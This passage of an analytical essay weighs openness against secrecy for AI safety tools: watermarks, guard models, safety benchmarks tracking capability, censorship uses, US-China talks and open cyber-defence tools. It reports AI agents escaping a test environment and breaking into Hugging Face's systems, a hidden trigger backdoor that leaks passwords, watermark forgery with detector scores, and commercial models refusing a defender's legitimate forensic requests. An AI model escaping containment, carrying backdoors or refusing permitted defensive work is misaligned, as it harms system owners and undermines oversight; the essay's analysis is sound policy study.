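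The EU has accepted a similar division. Companies may sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code tells them to keep signing keys confidential. It also requires a watermark in ordinary text longer than 200 tokens, but lets companies limit the detector to verified expert users. The stated reason for this limit is that text watermarks may be less reliable, not that they could be forged. A reader who suspects that an article came from a chatbot may therefore have no way to check.

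A watermark with separate keys for marking and checking would remove the conflict. In *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), Fairoze, Garg and colleagues proposed one that hides a digital signature in the text. But in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues judge that no scheme of this type is practical yet. Some versions work only if an unbroken stretch of the original text survives, and others are too hard to build for predictable text.

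Milis and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, then measured how much a public watermark detector would help attackers. They compared attackers who had no detector with attackers who could use one that gave either a yes-or-no answer or detailed scores. Attackers could often remove a watermark without any detector, though this made the text somewhat worse. A yes-or-no answer helped them a little, mostly because they could see when to stop. Detailed scores helped much more, as they do with guard models, and only these made forgery practical.

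They also propose splitting the secret between two keys. The program picks one of the keys at random for each token, so each key carries about half of the watermark. The company publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other private. Genuine text should score about equally on both keys, so a text that scores highly on the public key but no better than chance on the private one is probably forged. In their tests, the strongest forgeries passed the public detector almost every time, but the private check caught most of them.

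The split leaves the public detector with only half the signal, so it needs longer texts to reach the same confidence. The experiments mostly used texts of around 360 tokens, and many messages are shorter. A member of the public who checks a forgery will also get the wrong answer unless the company steps in.

### What secrecy hides from defenders

The strongest reason to publish filters anyway is that secrecy also hinders the people who would find and report their faults. Hall and colleagues point out that a weakness exists before anybody publishes it, and that hiding the system does not prevent an attacker from finding it. They add that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the testing that would reveal such weaknesses. These terms may deter honest researchers more than attackers, who are less likely to obey them.

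Open weights have already been useful to outsiders, who ran the models themselves to produce both Young's tests and the earlier finding that gpt-oss-safeguard lost accuracy in African languages. A platform that buys a hosted filter can also measure the filter's mistakes, but it pays for each test, and the supplier may change the filter before the testing is finished.

Attackers also probe hidden filters, because they learn something from every blocked message. In the earlier example, 20 accounts were enough to find a miss 98% of the time. Hiding a filter still helps, because those 200 attempts take time and leave a record, and the company may notice the pattern and respond. *Composable Trust for Language Models* notes that a hosted system can also reply with an ordinary answer instead of a clear refusal, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether an attempt worked.

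Finding a fault helps defenders only if they can fix it in time. Security researchers usually tell the developer first and publish after a delay, as the team that found a gap in DNA-order screening did in 2025. This works well for a hosted filter, which the company can update once for everyone. With a downloadable filter, every platform has to install the new version itself, and a platform without engineers may run the old one for years after its faults become public.

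The risk grows when many platforms use the same filter. If 500 small platforms install the same free filter with the same settings, an attacker who privately finds a message that passes one can probably use it on all of them. Platforms can reduce this risk by training the filter further on their own examples or combining it with another filter. But small platforms are the least likely to have the staff for this, and many would have no filter at all without the free one.

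### Where each side has the better case

For proof checkers and watermarking methods with secret keys, the case for openness is stronger than the case for secrecy. Outsiders can check these tools for faults, and studying them doesn't give an attacker a valid proof or the key. The keys should stay private, and so should any detector that returns detailed scores, at least until someone builds a practical text watermark that the public can check but not forge.

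The case for openness is also fairly strong for filters against spam and ordinary abuse, even though attackers can search for messages that the filters miss. Each miss usually does limited harm, the people who receive the messages can complain, and the platform can ban the sender. A filter that catches even half of the abuse is a large improvement for a platform that had no filter. The case is weaker where victims rarely complain, as with the grooming of children, because a miss may go unnoticed for a long time.

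The case for secrecy is stronger than the case for openness when a filter is meant to stop a powerful AI model from helping somebody with a weapon capable of mass killing. One miss might be enough, nobody would report it, and few organisations besides the model's developer need a copy of the filter. Being able to count attempts is also most valuable here, because ten blocked requests about the same pathogen are a warning. A developer who keeps such a filter private still needs outsiders to test it, and would be unwise to assume that attackers know nothing about how it works.

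## Safety methods that raise capability or serve censors and rival states

Some safety methods can do harm without anyone reversing or evading them. A method that makes a model easier to steer makes it more useful to whoever steers it, who could be a careless developer, a censor or a rival state. A secret key gives no protection against such users, because they want the method itself.

### Safety work that makes models more useful

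A capability externality is a gain in an AI system's general ability as a side effect of safety work. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices and use its scores to train the original model further. The raters may prefer polite and harmless answers, but they also prefer answers that do what the user asked.

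OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that the model's training improved both safety and capability. The trained models made up facts less often, and they wrote somewhat less toxic text when users asked them to be respectful. Raters also preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, with 175 billion.

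In *Topics for track IIs*, a briefing on unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, Guest and Williams (2024) explain why sharing safety methods with rival states worries governments. Teaching a rival to use RLHF makes accidents less likely, but it also helps the rival build more useful systems, including offensive ones. It may also narrow the gap between competing developers, a concern Bostrom raised about sharing source code.

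The size of the externality is unclear. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argued in a 2023 essay that the technique had done little to speed up AI, partly because developers could have got much of the same benefit by training models to imitate good answers. If he is right, keeping RLHF secret would have delayed useful chatbots only a little.

Interpretability research is the other common example. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American policy research institute, says interpretability findings have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers with less computing power, such as Chinese companies under US chip controls.

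RAND does not name the cases. Guest and Williams say more cautiously that interpretability work "seems to have contributed" to models that can handle longer texts. They cite *Hyena Hierarchy*, a 2023 paper by Michael Poli and colleagues, and *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey by Tilman Räuker and colleagues.

Most language models use an operation called attention, which compares each token with the ones before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Hyena replaces attention with an operation that needs less computation. Its designers chose between candidate operations partly by testing them on small recall tasks similar to those interpretability researchers had studied. Researchers at Anthropic had found components in language models that detect an earlier appearance of the current token and copy what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Maria Lopez"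 and the word "Maria" appears again, the component makes "Lopez" more likely. A design that cannot do this will probably make a poor language model, so the task serves as an early test that takes little computation.

Poli and colleagues reported that Hyena matched a standard model's quality with about 20% less computing power for training, on texts of about 2,000 tokens. But the connection to safety research is poorly documented. Researchers had used recall tasks to compare designs years earlier, and nobody has shown that the Hyena team would have failed without the interpretability findings. One plausible case seems a weak reason to withhold interpretability tools, which outsiders need to check what a model is doing.

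### Measuring the overlap between safety and capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked a related question: how far do tests that claim to measure safety really measure general ability? The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
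2. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from model to model. Each model's value is its capability score, and this one number captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the score on a safety test.

A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. When there are no ties, Spearman's formula for it is:

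ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on safety.

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Five models are too few to prove much. Five of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so chance alone would produce a result this high about 4% of the time.

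Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages. They adjusted every safety test so that a higher score means a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that the more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
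| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Avoids seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
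| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

GPQA counts as a safety test because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. The tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general ability more closely than a typical ability test tracked the others. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to capability.

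The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the first model scores better because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

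### What a high correlation shows

A high correlation means that the more capable models in the study also tended to score higher on the safety test. A developer who announces a better ETHICS score may therefore have only trained a larger model. Ren and colleagues cite a misleading score that Google DeepMind reported as a safety result. It measured accuracy on a part of the bias test BBQ that BBQ includes only for comparison, and that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

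But a property can be important even when the correlation is high. People need truthful models, for example, even if truthfulness improves with size. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve, which is sensible as long as larger models solve the other problems soon enough. A rank correlation doesn't show whether they will, because it would still be 0.9 in the example above if all five models were unsafe.

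A high correlation between safety and capability scores does not show that a safety method raises capability. Ren and colleagues compared different models, but measuring a method's effect on capability requires testing the same model with and without it, on both safety and capability tests. Developers who want to publish a safety method could usefully report both results. Ren and colleagues doubt that this practice would last, because later researchers drop such controls when training a better model is an easier way to raise a popular score. They prefer tests designed to separate safety from capability.

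A low correlation can mislead too. A test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero and would measure nothing.

These results are still useful for deciding which methods to share. Guest and Williams list safety topics they expect to have small externalities: keeping AI systems safe when they interact, stopping them from seeking excessive influence, and detecting when they behave abnormally. Ren and colleagues warn that such verbal arguments are poor at predicting how safety correlates with capability. Their MACHIAVELLI result gives some support to the expectation about the second topic, since more capable models were no better at avoiding power-seeking. They did not cover anomaly detection because it had no well-established test.

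### Later tests of the same question

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 tests, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. They grouped the tests by what each is meant to measure. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with tests of capability than with one another. The pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for newer ones.

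This partly contradicts Ren and colleagues, who found that bias tests were mostly separate from capability. The choice of score may explain the disagreement. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked tests of reasoning more closely than other tests of bias. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

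Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and neither refusal rate simply tracked capability. The main drawback of making a guard model or refusal method safer may therefore be excessive caution.

Desai and colleagues also found that tests graded by an AI model resembled one another, whatever they were designed to measure. Some of the correlation between a safety test and a capability test may therefore come from a shared format.

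Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16. The same answers could therefore support the claim that R-Judge measures capability or the claim that it doesn't, depending on which score is used. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

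They also warn about small samples. Across seven models, scores on two safety tests appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and colleagues' 26 models are a better basis than seven, but small differences in their results probably mean little.

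### How a safety tool can enforce censorship

Moderation tools and preference training will enforce whatever policy somebody gives them. A classifier learns to block whatever its examples label as forbidden, whether they are death threats or complaints about a mayor. Likewise, RAND points out that raters in RLHF could reward answers that support freedom and equality or answers that support the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

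China's rules for chatbots show how similar safety work and censorship can be. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which lists content that a chatbot must not produce. The list includes terrorist propaganda and pornography, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the national image. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They need another 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. Western developers also test for both dangerous answers and excessive refusals. In China, the second test stops developers from avoiding political trouble by having the model refuse every political question.

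In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and its chatbot would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. People who downloaded the weights found some of the same behaviour, so it did not come only from a filter on the company's website, although outsiders cannot tell which stage of training produced it. Perplexity, an American search company, then retrained the open weights to answer such questions. It built a classifier to recognise about 300 subjects that the Chinese authorities censor, and used it to find training prompts. A censor could have used the same classifier to block questions about those subjects.

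There is also evidence that language models are used as political filters. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked data set of 133,000 examples that a researcher had found on an unsecured server. It included instructions for a language model to flag posts on sensitive subjects, such as corruption, Taiwan and military affairs, a design similar to that of gpt-oss-safeguard. Nobody has established who built the system, but its stated purpose was "public opinion work", a term for government censorship and propaganda.

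Tools that match files against a list can also be used for censorship. In 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against fingerprints of known child abuse images. Security researchers objected that a government could order Apple to add political images to the list, and users would have no way of knowing. Apple said it would refuse any such order, but it paused the plan within weeks and dropped it in 2022.

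The marginal risk from a free guard model varies by government. China's censors have their own language models and large numbers of human reviewers, so an American guard model probably adds very little to what they have. It could be more useful to a government that wants to screen online posts automatically but cannot build its own system.

Such a government might get a poor filter, as platforms do, because open guard models often work badly outside English, but it may mind the errors less. Suppose people write a million posts a day, 1,000 of which criticise the government, and a filter misses 10% of the critical posts and wrongly blocks 5% of the others. It would block 900 critical posts and almost 50,000 others. A commercial platform would lose users at that error rate, but users can't switch to a competitor when the government controls every platform. The government may also be glad if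 people become afraid to mention politics at all.

Developers can make this misuse somewhat harder by releasing guard models that detect fixed categories, such as threats or sexual content, and can't apply a new policy. A censor would then need labelled examples and some skill to retrain the model. But this restriction would also make the model less useful to small platforms that want their own rules, and a determined government could pay for the retraining. For filters against ordinary abuse, I think flexible models are still worth releasing, mainly because general-purpose models that anyone can download already do the job about as well.

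### Locks for a rival's weapons

Governments faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons during the Cold War. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe out of concern that an ally's soldiers or a rogue officer might use one without permission.

In the early 1960s the United States also shared the basic idea behind PALs with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives two reasons, drawing on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Both countries wanted to prevent an accidental war, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. Early PALs were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about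 the weapons. Knowing how the lock worked did not reveal the codes.

The United States did not share permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, with Pakistan. According to RAND, American officials feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall danger. If a lock halved the chance that any one ready weapon would go off without permission, but the country then kept four times as many weapons ready, the total risk would double. RAND also mentions another obstacle, that American and Pakistani experts had little history of working together, and the *New York Times* reported in 2007 that legal restrictions had stood in the way.

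RAND applies the same reasoning to AI, comparing safety methods to seatbelts and brakes that let a driver go faster. An army that can control its AI systems better may use them for more dangerous tasks, which could cause accidents or start a crisis if the systems are still unreliable. Sharing a safety method with a rival makes everyone safer if the rival would put unreliable AI in its weapons anyway, but it could make things worse if the rival is holding back because its AI is unreliable.

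Permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, do not make the weapons more powerful, whereas methods such as RLHF make a model better at its tasks. The closest equivalents to PALs in AI are probably ways of protecting a model's weights from theft.

### Which safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of safety research in which rival states could cooperate at acceptable risk. They assessed verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations for four risks: the work might advance AI capability in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

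| Area | Advances capability in general | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or computing centres | Unlikely in most cases | Often avoidable | Possible, if inspectors see chips or security systems | Possible, if a hidden flaw lets a state fake compliance |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and standards | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Little direct risk, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
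| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possible, but perhaps a small addition | Possible, though partners might notice | Possible for national facilities | Considerable, through misuse or planted backdoors |
| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Mostly indirect | Possible, through ways of getting the best performance from a model | Depends on the subject | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests |

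Verification and protocols came out as the easier areas. Verification usually confirms a claim both sides already know about. An inspector might check how much computing power a company used to train a model without learning the training method. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. Protocols mostly record what all the parties already know, so little can leak.

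Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A shared computing centre that runs safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Testing software such as Inspect and Moonshot, which involves no national secrets, carries much less risk.

Evaluations are harder to classify as defensive or dual-use. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to draw out its full abilities, and the techniques they use can also improve a product. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tests, and developers later built the idea into their systems. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives a state that wants the skill a target to work toward, just as developers reuse some tests as training material. Tests for bias carry little of this risk.

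The ratings are expert judgements unsupported by measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to estimate the benefits of cooperation. Their rating of verification seems a little generous. A useful check of a claim about specialised chips may require detailed knowledge of the hardware, which is among states' most closely guarded secrets. As a remedy for hidden flaws, they propose developing the verification tools in the open and paying people who find faults in them, which fits the case for a commons better.

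### Whether withholding a method achieves much

RAND is more cautious than Bucknall and colleagues about sharing technical work. It prefers talks about risk management, incident reporting and "red lines" (levels of dangerous capability that would call for special concern). Such talks reveal less about how to build AI systems, and the United States might also learn from them, since all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting when RAND wrote. The two groups therefore agree about protocols but differ somewhat about verification, which is technical work.

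One reply is that China has excellent AI researchers who will find most of the same methods anyway. RAND partly agrees, but argues that even a lead of a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading companies becomes much faster. This is reasonable for a method that mainly raises capability. But if a method mainly prevents accidents, and Chinese developers would take six months to discover it, withholding it also leaves their systems less safe during that time, and an accident might not stay within China's borders.

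Sharing tools openly also rules out the distinction that RAND wants, because a laboratory in Beijing can download anything that a small platform in Nairobi can. A developer who wants to keep a method from a rival state has to keep it from nearly everyone else, including developers who would have used it to make their systems safer. Chinese developers also share safety tools openly, as Alibaba did with its Qwen3Guard models. For most published safety tools, I doubt that a rival gains enough to justify withholding them. Detailed methods for drawing out a model's skill at cyberattacks are a likely exception.

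### What the United States and China have discussed

The two governments have so far kept mostly to the topics that RAND considers safer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that their negotiators had exchanged views on AI during trade talks. Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

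Before the leaders met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and create a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Most of these aims would count as protocols in Bucknall and colleagues' scheme. Sharing testing practices is closer to evaluations, and its risk would depend on how much technical detail the two sides exchanged.

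Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and AI should not act alone in major military actions. The agreement he described goes further than the one Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But this account comes from an American official's television interview, and the Chinese statement that Rediff quotes says only that AI should remain under human control.

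Trump and Xi disagreed about wider rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* quotes Trump as opposing any "globalist" regulation of AI. None of these reports mentions an exchange of code, test questions or training methods. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

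The incident channel is the most practical result so far, although Veja reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides still had to settle its details. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why the channel could matter. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and says who answers at each end. Bucknall and colleagues had suggested cooperating on a common definition of an AI incident. Without one, officials who find foreign AI agents in their power grid may not agree on whether to use the channel.

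## Open tools for cyber defence

Vulnerability finders are the hardest safety tools to classify. An intruder can use one without reversing it or giving it a new policy, because finding a flaw takes the same work whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software ran into this difficulty when they covered programs that defenders used every day. The two uses differ only after the flaw is found, in who acts first, who can write a patch, and how long the patch takes to reach users.

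### From finding a flaw to fixing it

The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Windows and used it for spying, reportedly for years, before telling Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Many organisations had not installed the patch, although it was free, effective and two months old.

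Usually only the people who maintain a program can issue a patch, and only the people who run it can install the patch, while an attacker needs no help from either group. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions to see what changed, so anyone who has not updated may be in more danger than before the patch was released.

AI has so far sped up finding vulnerabilities more than fixing them. The team behind OpenSSL used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). If each one takes a working day to check, the workload has grown from less than half of one person's time to more than three people's. Maintainers used to complain that AI-generated reports were worthless, and the developer of cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped paying rewards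 for reports in January 2026 for that reason. Since the spring, many more of the reports have been correct, so maintainers can't ignore them.

Many of the reports are also duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that the kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. This suggests that an attacker with those tools would find the same flaws too. If so, a maintainer who runs a public bug-finding tool first and fixes the flaws it finds will remove much of the tool's usefulness to attackers.

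Large companies can use AI models to find and fix security flaws in their own systems. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal campaign in which more than 250 people used the company's latest models to search over 100 service areas. Many of the models' findings were not worth an engineer's time, since 37% were duplicates and the team could reproduce only 19.5% on running software. The testing was worthwhile because fewer than 1% of the reproduced findings were false alarms. Later checks showed that some patches engineers had accepted into the code had not yet reached all of the company's machines. These are OpenAI's own figures, but it had little reason to invent the problem with the patches. A volunteer who maintains a small program has to do the same work without a large staff.

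### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a group of its AI agents with reduced safeguards when they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Both sides of the argument about open tools now cite the breach, mostly because of what happened when Hugging Face tried to investigate it with AI.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* reports that closed AI tools blocked Hugging Face's investigation of an intrusion because they could not distinguish attackers from defenders. It says Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and "contain the intrusion".

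Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports most of this. Its staff first sent the attackers' commands and exploit code to commercial models, whose safeguards rejected the requests. The disclosure does not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. GLM 5.2 then helped the staff reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours, and Hugging Face thinks it would usually have taken days.

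But Hugging Face credits GLM 5.2 with the forensic analysis, not with containing the attack. A separate monitoring system, which also used a language model, had raised the alarm. To contain the attack, the staff closed the two weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The analysis may well have shown them which credentials to replace, so NVIDIA's version has some basis, but NVIDIA gives the open model more credit than Hugging Face did.

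Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose and check, before any incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. This would prevent them from being locked out and keep the attackers' data, including any working passwords, on the defenders' own systems. The second benefit would remain even if every commercial provider had accepted the requests.

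Another remedy is for providers to verify defenders in advance and relax the safeguards for them. OpenAI had started such a programme five months before the breach. This remedy also requires preparation, because an organisation can't easily prove who it is during a break-in.

The breach provides little evidence about how much open models help attackers, because the agents that broke in were running on closed models whose own developer had lowered the safeguards. It better supports the narrower claim that safeguards which judge a request only by its content will sometimes stop the wrong person.

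### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Its stated purpose is to give defenders open AI tools they can inspect, change and run themselves. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Palantir and Dell among the founders and notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Amazon.

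At the launch, NVIDIA promised open models, data and software for controlling AI agents. SpaceXAI had published the code of its Grok coding agent and said it planned to release the weights of its Grok models. A week later, NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reported on what members had contributed. The tools differ greatly in how useful they would be to an attacker.

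| Tool | Contributor | What it does | Likely value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Hugging Face | Stores model weights in a file that cannot run hidden code | Almost none |
| Cedar | Amazon | Lets a company set exact limits on what an AI agent may do | Almost none |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | Labels harmful content | Some, for practising evasion |
| Garak | NVIDIA | Tests language models for leaks and ways round their safeguards | Some, against other people's models |
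| VulnHunter | Capital One | Looks for flaws in code | Potentially high, where nobody has repaired the flaws |

Safetensors and Garak existed years before the alliance, so their presence on the list does not show that the alliance led to their release. Mistral, however, released Shieldstral on the day of the second announcement. NVIDIA's two announcements list tools but give no figures for flaws repaired or attacks stopped.

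The alliance asked regulators to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". That description fits Safetensors, but it is much less convincing for a program that finds flaws in any code it is given. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* objects that attackers can use the same open models without being refused. NVIDIA accepts that people can misuse open models or remove their safeguards, but replies that closed systems carry these risks too and that determined attackers will look for powerful AI wherever they can get it.

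Two of the alliance's members have since described the drawbacks of openness in more detail. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) covers a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that users of a downloaded model may have to supply their own safeguards, and that somebody may have tampered with the model before it reached them. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public data set and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba. The altered model leaked a project's passwords when a secret trigger appeared.

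A defender who gives an open model access to its logs and credentials should take that experiment seriously. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a model's cryptographic signature, which shows that the file is the one its developer published but not that the developer trained it honestly. Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers also disclose its training data and code, offers more reassurance about training, but its security lead told Swissinfo (*Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*) that it still has considerable limitations.

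### Who gains from open tools

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance have commercial reasons to favour open models. NVIDIA sells the processors that people use to run them. The alliance argues on its website, in *AI security has to be built in the open*, that open models spread competition beyond model developers to "chips, applications, and services", which are the businesses of many members. CrowdStrike is adapting one of NVIDIA's small open models for its own commercial security product.

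OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest, because they sell access to closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position. But Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting open-weight models in July, although most of their own models are closed. Anthropic had not signed, and its head of international business later said that open weights carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

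The two camps also overlap. IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* reports that NVIDIA, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation belong both to the alliance and to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme. Companies that use both kinds of tool presumably find each useful. The commercial interests are therefore a reason to check each side's claims, such as NVIDIA's account of the breach, but they do not show which side is right.

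### SAFE and the sharing of incidents

The alliance's second proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is easier to justify than an open vulnerability finder. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish advice on preventing them. Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat contributed to the first draft, which the Linux Foundation published for comment on 4 August (Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*).

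Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the proposed deadlines. A member would:

- warn affected organisations as soon as possible;
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate;
- report on repairs within 90 days.

Members would have to preserve evidence such as prompts and records of what an agent did. They would also have to report an incident even if the people or agents responsible believed they were working in a simulation, a rule that seems to have been written with the Hugging Face breach in mind.

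An incident report can help an attacker if it describes a weakness that still exists. SAFE's draft reduces this danger by starting with a confidential report, but the public account is due 60 days before the report on repairs, so it could appear before the weakness is fixed. The words "where appropriate" could let a member withhold details that would help an attacker, but a member could also use them to avoid embarrassment. The larger problem is that SAFE binds only those who join. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents have caused some of the best-known incidents, were not founding members of the alliance. The alliance's website still describes SAFE as a request for comments.

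### Restricted access to the strongest finders

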